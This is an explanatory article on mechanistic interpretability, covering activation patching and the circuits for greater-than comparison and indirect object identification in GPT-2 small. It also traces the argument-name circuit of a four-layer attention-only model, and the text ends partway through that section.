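# Small task circuits in GPT-2 and comparable models: greater-than comparison, docstring completion and gendered pronouns

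## What a circuit is, and how researchers test one

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A language model learns to predict the next word through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. No one writes the resulting procedure, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They often describe what they find as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they believe produces one particular behaviour.

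In 2023, researchers traced three circuits for narrow behaviours that can each be described in a line or two. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 32, so that the war ends after it starts.

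Another circuit completes Python docstrings. A docstring is the description at the top of a function, and by one convention it lists the function's arguments in order, a line for each:

```
def resize(self, path, owner, width, colour, limit):
    """change a picture

    :param width: new size
    :param colour: fill
    :param
```

The next word should be `limit`. The model for this task is a four-layer toy model, much smaller than GPT-2 small, trained on English text and Python code. It is "attention-only", which means it lacks one of the usual kinds of component. The pronoun task uses GPT-2 small. After a prompt such as "So Sarah is a really great friend, isn't", the model scores "she" above "he", and if David replaces Sarah, it scores "he" above "she".

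### From tokens to scores

All of these models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The year 1732 becomes the two tokens "17" and "32", so the war sentence can stop halfway through a year. Each token has its own vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and the residual stream at the token's position starts with this vector.

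The residual stream is a running sum. Every component reads the current total, computes a result from it, and adds that result back. No component overwrites anything, though a later one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that all layers use but that does no processing itself.

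Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to that point. Where a key matches the query well, the head gives that position a large weight. It then averages the value vectors by weight and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the current position's stream. For a head at position *t*, with *x* for the stream:

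output(*t*) = W_O · Σₛ A(*t*,*s*) · W_V · *x*(*s*)

A(*t*,*s*) is the weight on position *s*, and the weights sum to one. Queries and keys determine A, so they alone determine where the head copies from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this separation, and researchers use it in nearly every explanation of a head, describing where the head attends separately from what it writes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.1 is head 1 of layer 9.

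The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the feed-forward part of each layer. It reads the stream at one position only, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The docstring model has no MLPs, so it must process argument names by moving information between positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix (the "unembedding") to get a raw score, or logit, for each of roughly 50,000 tokens. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

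This sum makes circuit analysis possible. Head 9.1 receives the original token vector plus the output of every head and MLP in layers 0 to 8. A researcher can therefore change one term, such as the output of head 5.5, for head 9.1 alone while every other component still receives the original. The model can then be treated as a graph in which each component is a node and each such term is an edge, including those that skip many layers. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

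Layer normalisation complicates this picture slightly. It rescales the stream before each component reads it, and the scale depends on the whole sum. The usual defence, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that for a fixed input the step is close to a linear map with one scaling factor, which changes the size of all contributions together.

Additivity also lets researchers inspect a component with little computation. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate state of the residual stream, or one component's output, by the model's output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It can show, for example, that a head's output raises the score of "she" and lowers that of "he". The lens doesn't show indirect effects, so the scores may look like noise for a head that matters only because its output changes where a later head attends.

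### Heads that depend on other heads

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a head can use the output of an earlier component. In Q-composition, the earlier output enters the head's query and changes what the head matches against. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

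The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the name splits into "Durs" and "ley". A head that simply matched the current "Durs" with the earlier "Durs" would land on the earlier "Durs" and copy that, which is no help. The model needs the token *after* the match, and it gets there with two heads:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "ley" it writes that the preceding token was "Durs".
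2. In a later layer, at the second "Durs", the induction head's query matches positions whose *preceding* token was "Durs". The note at "ley" is part of the key there, so the head attends to "ley".
3. It copies "ley" to the current position and raises its logit.

K-composition links the two heads and requires at least two layers. Elhage and colleagues found this in a two-layer attention-only model, then tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads still attended to the right place, even though they could not rely on the statistics of ordinary text.

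### Activation patching

Attention patterns and the logit lens only show a model's internal state. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, contrasts them with activation patching, which changes that state. Patching uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which closely matches it but has the deciding information missing or changed. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its components' outputs, then runs it on the other prompt while replacing a chosen component's output with the saved one.

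Suppose the clean prompt is the sentence about Sarah and the corrupted prompt replaces her with David. The measure is the logit difference, the score of "she" minus the score of "he", which is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. All numbers here are invented. If we rerun the clean prompt but give head X the output it had on the David prompt, the difference drops from +4 to +1. Doing the same with head Y only lowers it to +3.9, so head Y hardly matters. Head X accounts for 3 of the 8 points between the two prompts, and seems to carry information about which person the sentence is about.

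This does not yet show what X does, because its output reaches every later component. Path patching restricts the replacement to chosen edges. Suppose changing X's output only where it enters the final logits lowers the difference to +3.5, while changing it only where it enters the query of a later head Z lowers it to +1.5. Then most of X's effect runs through Z. X influences where Z attends, which is Q-composition, and Z is the next head to examine. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching in roughly this role, working backwards from the logits one group of heads at a time. In its version, an effect may pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

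Replacing a component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt is also called resample ablation. Older methods set the output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never receive in normal use, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages. Conmy and colleagues prefer real activations from another prompt, arguing that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would not otherwise reach. To test a finished circuit, researchers resample-ablate everything *outside* it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness.

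Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching can only trace the difference between the two prompts. Swapping Sarah for David will reveal components that handle the name's gender, but not those that make the model expect a pronoun, since it expects one in both prompts. The results also depend on the measure. Components add to logits, so a logit difference reflects their contributions fairly evenly. Probabilities reflect them less evenly. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the same 2-point rise in a logit might add 1 percentage point of probability or 40, depending on where the model started. This caveat applies to the greater-than task, whose usual measure is a probability difference (total probability on valid end years minus total probability on invalid ones).

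### Why the direction of a patch matters

Researchers can patch activations in two directions, which test different things. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components the behaviour needs. "Denoising" puts clean activations into a corrupted run to show which components are enough to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, a single unit of an MLP, acts as an AND gate, responding only when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Corrupting the early head in a clean run removes the answer, so noising identifies the head. Restoring that head in a corrupted run has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Only restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", since its saved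 output already reflects everything upstream.

Now suppose two heads do the same job and either would suffice, an OR gate. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. For two components A and B that feed a third, C:

| How C combines A and B | Corrupted activation into the clean run | Clean activation into the corrupted run |
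|---|---|---|
| AND | A, B or C breaks the behaviour | only C restores it |
| OR | only C breaks it | A, B or C restores it |
| Sum | A or B weakens it, C breaks it | A or B restores part, C restores it |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalised this to circuit search in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Noising recovers whole AND gates and whole sums but can miss parts of OR gates, while denoising can miss parts of AND gates. Most search methods rely on noising. A faithfulness check will not expose the missing parts of an OR gate, because one branch is enough to reproduce the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising on language models, the OR gates they found typically joined backup paths for the same function.

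Redundancy in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, and the remaining 30% is often large enough to notice.

### The circuit that set the pattern

The three 2023 studies had a precedent in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, attend to the token just after it. Both signal that the name is repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that signal to the end of the sentence, where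 it enters the queries of the name mover heads and steers their attention away from "John". The name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name but lower its logit; Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. The seventh class, eight backup name movers, takes over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled. When all other heads are ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, though later work has given reasons to be cautious about such scores.

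Conmy and colleagues describe a routine for this kind of research. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and whole MLPs. Next they patch repeatedly, discard the parts that don't matter, and try to explain what remains. Researchers patched by hand for greater-than and docstrings, and used an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) for pronouns.

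### The algorithm and the parts that carry it out

An explanation of this kind makes two claims. The first is that the model follows a particular algorithm, in this case noting the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other. The second is that particular heads, MLPs and edges carry out those steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where" of an explanation. Either claim can be right while the other is wrong, and the IOI work has an example of each.

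Wang and colleagues identified the copying step before they had found all the heads that could perform it. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all the name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, and the model still output the remaining name. The model was still using the same algorithm, but their list of heads was missing the eight backups.

The S-inhibition heads show the opposite risk, because an ordinary patching experiment could find all the right heads and edges without showing what information they carry. These heads could pass along the repeated *name*, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears, or a *position*, so that the name movers avoid the place where the first "John" stands. Wang and colleagues built prompts for which these two explanations predict different results, and patched the duplicate token and induction heads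 that supply the signal. Changing the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names while keeping the positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore send mainly position information. The S-inhibition heads also write some information about the name itself, but the position has the greater effect.

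Even in very small networks, several explanations can fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork had several consistent interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms against the full network, and both scored perfectly on an intervention test, each in more than one location. Nobody can run such an enumeration on GPT-2 small, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. A richer task might rule out more explanations, or a bigger network might allow more.

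The way a task is implemented may also be specific to one trained model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small on IOI with five models of the same architecture, which were trained with the same recipe and differed from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer. (Such a set is only a bottleneck for the answer, not a whole circuit, so it can be far smaller than 26 heads.) GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 heads, while in each of the other models exactly one pair was enough. Under a stricter threshold, some of those five needed two heads and others three.

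## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2023, even language models much larger than GPT-2 small often struggled with arithmetic, so Hanna and colleagues needed a number comparison that appears in ordinary prose to study anything mathematical in GPT-2 small. They chose sentences about how long something lasted, because the end year has to come after the start year.

### The task and its two measures

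Every prompt follows the template "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". XX is the first two digits of the starting year and YY is the last two, so in the sentence about the war of 1732, XX is 17 and YY is 32. Any two-digit number above YY is a valid continuation. Hanna and colleagues took 120 nouns from FrameNet, a database of word meanings. Each names something that can last, such as a siege, a coma or a romance.

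The choice of years depends on how GPT-2 splits numbers. Its tokenizer keeps frequent strings whole, so 1732 is two tokens, but 1700 is one, as are years in the twentieth century. In normal text, "17" is never followed by a separate "00" token, so training does not teach the model to predict "00" after "17", whatever its ability to handle dates. Hanna and colleagues left out all single-token years. They also left out the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. YY therefore runs from 02 to 98, and their main test set draws on 768 start years between 1000 and 1899.

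They ran the model on 10,000 prompts and averaged its predictions for each YY. Probability jumps just after the start year, stays high for 15 to 20 years and then drops. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects the training data, since wars and pilgrimages have typical lengths. The model's output would then mix a comparison with a guess about duration. Their main measure ignores the second part:

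probability difference = (sum of *p*(*y*) over all *y* > YY) − (sum of *p*(*y*) over all *y* ≤ YY)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of the two-digit token *y*. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. If the model gave no probability to other tokens, this average would mean that about 91% of the probability was on valid years and 9% on invalid ones.

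A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score on this measure without using the start year at all. The second measure guards against that:

cutoff sharpness = *p*(YY + 1) − *p*(YY − 1)

The model that always answers 99 would score zero on this measure for every start year except 98. GPT-2 small scores 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). That is a clear step between the two nearby years being compared, because many years share the probability. If 90% were spread evenly over 20 years, each would get 4.5%.

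The model's top prediction is valid on all the prompts, and 98.6% of its top five predictions are valid. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17" so that the model also had to supply the century, 94% of the probability on its hundred most likely tokens went to valid continuations. They looked for a circuit only for the last two digits.

### Searching backwards from the output

The corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally makes years above 32 more likely will then make years above 01 more likely, including 02 to 32. Those are wrong answers for the original sentence, so the probability difference falls. The fall should be largest for late start years, because the patched component can make 89 wrong answers more likely when the start year is 90, but only four when it is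 05.

Patching with the 01 prompt will also not reveal components that only create the expectation of an end year in the same century, because both prompts call for one. Hanna and colleagues also searched by noising alone, which can miss a component if others can fully take over its role.

They started with the direct paths to the output. For each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, they replaced only the component's direct contribution to the final logits and recorded the change in probability difference. They did this only at the last position, because outputs at other positions cannot reach the final logits directly. To save computing time, they used 490 prompts, five for each start year. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

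Those four MLPs cannot do the task alone. An MLP reads only its own position, and the token at the last position is "17", so an attention head has to bring the "32" there. To find which heads do this, Hanna and colleagues repeated the search one step further back, beginning with MLP 11. MLP 10 can affect the output both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both routes at once when they looked for the components that feed it. They treated MLPs 9 and 8 the same way, with more routes each time.

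| Routes patched for each component C | Components that matter most |
|---|---|
| C → logits | MLPs 8 to 11, head 9.1 |
| C → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| C → MLP 10 → logits, and C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| C → MLP 9 → logits, directly or through later MLPs | MLP 8, head 9.1 |
| C → MLP 8 → logits, directly or through later MLPs | heads 8.11, 8.8, 7.10, 6.9, 5.5 and 5.1 |

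In GPT-2, the attention heads in each layer run before its MLP, so head 9.1 can feed MLP 9 and head 8.11 can feed MLP 8. Many of these heads also have a weak direct effect on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues included their edges to the logits in the circuit. With everything else resample-ablated, the circuit keeps 89.5% of the model's probability difference.

The paper's text lists seven heads, but the captions to two plots name heads 7.11 and 8.10. These look like typos for 7.10 and 8.11, since the paper elsewhere treats 7.10 as part of the circuit and an appendix describes 7.11 as absent from it. The same appendix leaves head 6.1 out of the original circuit, but Hanna and colleagues include it on their conference poster, which brings the total to eight heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, also count eight heads and four MLPs.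 Papers that refer to "the greater-than circuit" may therefore mean slightly different sets of components.

A method that doesn't use patching gives some independent support for the connections. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from the score of one output token in a single ordinary run and work backwards. They divide the credit for that score among the components in proportion to what each one contributed, then divide each component's credit among the components that feed it. This recovered the main routes of the IOI and greater-than circuits, which path patching had already established. Such credit does not prove causal importance, though. On IOI, components in layer 0 received a lot of it even on control prompts without the task.

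### How the start year reaches the heads

The search so far traces the circuit back only to the heads that feed the MLPs. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues continue to the input by patching the heads' queries, keys and values separately. Corrupting the values destroys the circuit's performance, whereas corrupting the queries and keys lowers it by 15%. So the heads matter mostly for what they copy. Where they attend has some effect because the strength of their attention to the start year varies with YY, and is rather low when YY is 01. The corrupted prompt therefore both supplies a different year and weakens the copying.

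The values at the start year's position depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These components process the start year before later heads move information about it. Head 0.5 is in the first layer, so it can only read the token vectors, and MLP 0 also seems to depend mainly on those.

Hanna and colleagues did not trace the queries. When they tested the extended circuit, they gave the queries clean input from every earlier component. Anyone who lists the circuit's edges therefore has to decide which edges into the queries to include. Conmy and colleagues found that these edges would make up more than half of the circuit if all were included, so they connected only the earlier MLPs to the queries, which gave a circuit of 262 edges. auto_circuit, a library for patching experiments, uses the same shortcut in its *Greaterthan official* code.

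### Matching the algorithm to the parts

The algorithm that Hanna and colleagues propose has four steps, each with its own components:

1. MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 process the start year at its own position.
2. Heads in layers 5 to 9 copy it to the last position.
3. MLP 8 passes information about it to the later MLPs.
4. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the scores of later years.

Two observations support the second step. At the last position, the heads in the circuit attend to YY. Hanna and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs and found that these outputs boost the start year more than any other token. Under this measure, "32" is a wrong end year for a war that starts in 1732, so the boost makes more sense as a record of the start year that later components can use.

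Later work suggests that the heads find the year in different ways. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrix that determines a head's attention into separate directions. In head 9.1, several directions help pick out the last two digits of the year, while head 6.9 relies mostly on one. Head 9.1 also has other uses, and *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, by Gould, Ho and colleagues, studies its role in how the model handles time sequences.

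Applying the logit lens to an MLP gives a grid of logits with a row for each start year and a column for each end year. A component that computes greater-than should raise the logits to the right of the diagonal, where the end year is later than the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 show this triangle. MLP 11 shows a band, raising the logits for roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which Hanna and colleagues interpret as a limit on duration. MLP 8 shows only the diagonal, much like the heads.

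If MLP 8 doesn't raise later years itself, most of its effect should pass through the MLPs after it. To check this, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct path to the logits and its indirect paths separately, and did the same for MLPs 9 and 10:

| Component | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
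| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 can only affect the output directly, because no MLP comes after it. The drops add up to 185% rather than 100%, partly because an effect that runs from MLP 8 through MLP 10 can appear in both rows. Later MLPs tend to act on the output more directly.

The poster labels all four MLPs as boosting later years, and Haklay and colleagues likewise count two functional groups in the circuit. This grouping hides both the difference between MLP 8 and the other three and a gap in the explanation. Patching shows that the later MLPs need something from MLP 8 that depends on the start year, but it doesn't show what MLP 8 adds to the information the heads have already written.

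The logit lens skips the layer normalisation that comes before the real output, so Hanna and colleagues repeated their logit-lens analyses with patching. They replaced a component's direct contribution with its contribution on the 01 prompt and subtracted the new logits from the old, with layer normalisation applied to both. The patterns were essentially the same and differed only in size.

### How neurons add up to a comparison

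Knowing that MLP 10 raises later years does not explain how it does so. It has 3,072 neurons. Each one computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and multiplies a fixed output vector by that number. Through the output matrix, this vector becomes a fixed list of effects on the logits. For start year *s* and end year *y*, neuron *j* contributes

*a*ⱼ(*s*) · *v*ⱼ(*y*)

where *a*ⱼ is the activation and *v*ⱼ is the fixed list. The start year affects only *a*ⱼ. A larger activation stretches the list and a negative one flips it, but neither can move the point at which the list changes from low to high. Greater-than needs exactly that point to move, because the cutoff must lie after 32 for one sentence and after 57 for another. No single neuron can do this.

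A sum of neurons can. Take an invented model with four possible end years, 1 to 4, and three start years, 1 to 3. It has three neurons:

| Neuron | Active for start years | Effect on year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 1 only | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 only | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Neuron A always prefers the later half of the range, so its cutoff is right only for start year 2. Neuron B raises a single year and neuron C lowers one. None of them compares anything, but their sum does:

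| Start year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Every valid year gets +1 and every invalid year gets −1. Two neurons could not produce this grid, because its three rows are linearly independent and each neuron can add only multiples of one row. By the same argument, a perfectly sharp step for all 97 start years from 02 to 98 would take at least 97 neurons, so a smaller group can only approximate it.

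When Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP 10 neuron's direct contribution to the logits, most neurons had almost no effect on the probability difference. They then examined the ten that mattered most. The fourth raises the logits of later years whatever the start year. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century and few valid answers remain. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others.

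The summed effects of the ten neurons form a rough greater-than pattern. Summing the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one, with a consistent rise from YY to YY + 1. Patching the ten together had the same effect as adding up their separate effects, so the sum fairly describes their direct effect. Hanna and colleagues judge the match from plots and do not give a score for the ten neurons alone. They studied only MLP 10 this closely but report that the other MLPs also spread the comparison over many neurons.

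MLPs can also be divided into units other than neurons. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) ranks 9,208 units built from GPT-2 small's MLP weights by their importance for greater-than. At least two of the top three units in layer 10 respond most strongly to numbers and years in Wikipedia text, such as "published in 1758". The top units in layer 6 respond to things like measurements and punctuation. A language model wrote these descriptions from 20 passages per unit, so they are rough. They are consistent with layer 10 handling years, but a unit can respond to a year without comparing it to anything. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also uses greater-than as a test case. It uses transcoders, which replace MLPs with units meant to be easier to interpret.

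### Start years lie in order, but the order hardly matters

A model that does arithmetic might represent numbers in a way that reflects their order. To check this, Hanna and colleagues took 97 prompts, one for each start year, and recorded the input to each of the four MLPs at the last position. They reduced these vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The start years appeared in order along a curve, increasing clockwise.

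The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, had the same structure, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, did not. The order therefore seems to reach the MLPs through the relevant heads. The model's token vectors for the years are already in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster, so the heads only have to bring the two groups together and move the information to the end of the sentence.

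Earlier work also gave reason to suppose that GPT-2 might compute greater-than from its ordered representations of years. In a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), researchers had found ordered representations only after the network stopped overfitting its training examples and began to generalise.

The causal tests did not support this. Ablating the directions found by PCA changed the model's performance very little. In the revised version of their paper, Hanna and colleagues added a stronger test. They erased the start year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, which removes all the information about a property that a linear function could extract from a vector. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, about four-fifths of its original value.

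This result is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that reads the year off the curve, but it has several possible explanations. MLPs are nonlinear, so they may use information about the year that LEACE cannot remove. Some information about the year may also come from components that LEACE did not modify. Or the MLPs may only require the 97 start years to have distinguishable vectors, in which case their order would be a by-product of how the model learned numbers. Hanna and colleagues conclude only that the ordered structure may not fully explain the behaviour.

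*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a later paper, examines how GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, adds two numbers. GPT-J represents numbers along a helix, a curve that combines steady growth with repeating cycles. Patching 11 of its MLPs at the last token gives 95% of the effect of patching all 28. The paper also replaces an MLP's output with one modelled as the helix for the sum, and measures how much of the MLP's effect this recovers. From about layer 19, the helix fits less well and the MLPs act more directly on the answer. GPT-2 small has a similar division between MLPs that prepare the result and MLPs that act on the output, but the GPT-J findings don't establish that GPT-2 small uses its ordered years in the same way. Addition also demands more than comparison, since the network has to produce a new number and not just favour a range.

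### Memorised table or arithmetic?

The weak causal evidence limits what Hanna and colleagues can say about the algorithm. In the first version of their paper, they contrasted the circuit with simple memorisation and described a mechanism that generalises across contexts. In the conference proceedings abstract, they still call the mechanism "complex but general". In the revised version, they removed "general" and placed the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

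The model could have memorised individual facts, such as the dates of particular wars, but this can't explain much of its behaviour. The prompts combine 120 nouns with hundreds of years, and few texts can have included combinations such as a coma that began in 1437. The model could instead have memorised a table that lists, for each start year from 02 to 98, which end years to make more likely. The attention heads would supply the start year (YY), and the MLPs would retrieve the matching row. Such a table would work for any noun and any century, so success on new sentences doesn't rule it out.

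Hanna and colleagues cite the failed tests of number structure and the model's inability to do closely related tasks as evidence for a table. For instance, the model always repeats YY after "17YY is smaller than 17", although a general ability to compare numbers should help with that task too. The model also uses the circuit on some prompts that call for a smaller number, such as those about years BC. A stored response that some contexts wrongly trigger would easily explain this.

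They argue against plain memorisation on the grounds that even a lookup table would need sophisticated machinery around it. The model has to identify that the sentence calls for a later number, pick out the right number from the text and apply the right response to it. It does this in several kinds of sentence, though imperfectly. This is a reasonable argument that the retrieval is general, but the comparison itself could still be a lookup table.

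Chen, Plaat and van Stein use "lookup" in a broader sense, which can cause confusion. They build on earlier work that treats each MLP neuron as a key paired with a value. The key is the neuron's input weights, which determine how strongly it matches the residual stream, and the value is its output weights, which determine what it adds. Any MLP fits this description, including the ones in GPT-J that add numbers, so it doesn't settle whether the keys and values in GPT-2's MLPs encode a separate answer for each year or use something that all the years share.

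Behaviour alone is unlikely to show whether the model uses a memorised table or the order of the years. In a toy model of modular addition, researchers can leave some pairs of numbers out of the training data and see whether the network still gets them right. But GPT-2's training text must have contained the two-digit numbers in order many times, and the task has only 97 start years, so there is no obvious unseen case on which a table would fail. A test of the model's internals could be more informative. If the MLPs use the order of the years, moving the representation of 32 along the curve towards 40 should also move the cutoff. Ablation cannot show this, because it removes the year without replacing it with another.

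## The docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only model

The comparison in the greater-than circuit takes place inside MLPs, and Hanna and colleagues could explain that step only in part. A model without MLPs is easier to follow because attention heads do all the computation between the token vectors and the output. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced how such a model completes argument names, recording what information moves between token positions in each layer.

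### Choosing the task

The model, attn-only-4l, is one of a set of toy language models that Neel Nanda trained and released for interpretability research. It has four layers of eight attention heads, and its residual stream has 512 numbers at each position. Heimersheim and Janiak searched code for text that this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. Docstrings were the clearest example they found.

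The circuit Heimersheim and Janiak traced seems to need only three levels of composition, so readers asked why three layers were not enough. Nanda replied that the three-layer model may have lacked data or capacity, since its training text had only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. Heimersheim and Janiak agreed that the difference between the three-layer and four-layer models looked like a coincidence, and had since found that three-layer models with MLPs can do the task. The difference was useful for finding a task, but it doesn't show how many layers the task requires.

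### Three possible algorithms

One of their randomly generated functions has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`. After docstring lines for `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`, and the model gets such cases right about 75% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak considered three algorithms that could produce this result:

- **Name matching:** find the last documented name in the definition and predict the argument after it. They call this "docstring induction".
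- **Line counting:** on the third line, predict the third argument.
- **Exclusion:** predict an argument that the docstring has not used yet, with a preference for earlier ones.

All three give `files`, so ordinary docstrings cannot tell them apart. Heimersheim and Janiak therefore added arguments to the definition that the docstring skips. The following prompt is adapted from one that Conmy and colleagues print, with the same argument names:

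```
def convert(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """process input data

    :param state: current mode
    :param size: pattern design
    :param
```

The right answer is now `shape`, and only name matching gives it:

| Algorithm | Without extra arguments | With extra arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | `files` (right) | `shape` (right) |
| Line counting | `files` (right) | `state` (wrong) |
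| Exclusion | `files` (right) | `files` (wrong) |

Accuracy falls to 56% on these prompts, compared with 17% for guessing among the six names. Heimersheim and Janiak attribute the drop to an odd prompt with a less clear answer. Interference from line counting may also contribute. They are "quite certain" that the model uses both name matching and line counting to some degree, and any line counting still active now favours `state`. Line counting seemed to them the less robust of the two, though they looked only briefly. They did not investigate why the model has both.

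The 56% is a rough figure, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, because they used 50 prompts for all their experiments. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same model on 10,000 prompts with this layout, and it chose the right one of 14 names on 6,464 of them. The model still failed on more than a third of the prompts, whereas GPT-2 small almost never fails on greater-than or IOI.

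### Following the names through the layers

Heimersheim and Janiak measured the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other argument name, including the replacement names in the corrupted prompts. This difference averages only 0.5 on clean prompts. The corrupted prompts replace some argument names with random words and keep everything else, so the experiments do not cover why the model predicts an argument name rather than some other kind of token. Heimersheim and Janiak show results for patching corrupted activations into clean runs (noising). They also ran nearly all the experiments the other way, with clean activations in corrupted runs, and chose the plots that contained all the information.

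For each corruption, they first patched the residual stream at one position and one layer boundary at a time. This shows where the model still needs the missing information:

| Names replaced | Before layer 1 | Between layers 1 and 2 | Between layers 2 and 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shape` in the definition | `shape` | `shape` | `shape` | last `param` |
| `state` and `size` in the definition | `size` | comma after `size` | `shape` | last `param` |
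| `state` and `size` in the docstring | `size` | last `param` | last `param` | last `param` |

The table gives the most important position in each case. They then patched the output of every head at every position to find which heads move the information.

**Replacing the answer.** The name `shape` stays at its own position until layer 3, which copies it to the last `param`, where the model makes its prediction. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 have the largest effect there. Both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as strongly to `shape`. Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument mover heads. They also copy some of the wrong names, so one would expect a small average logit difference.

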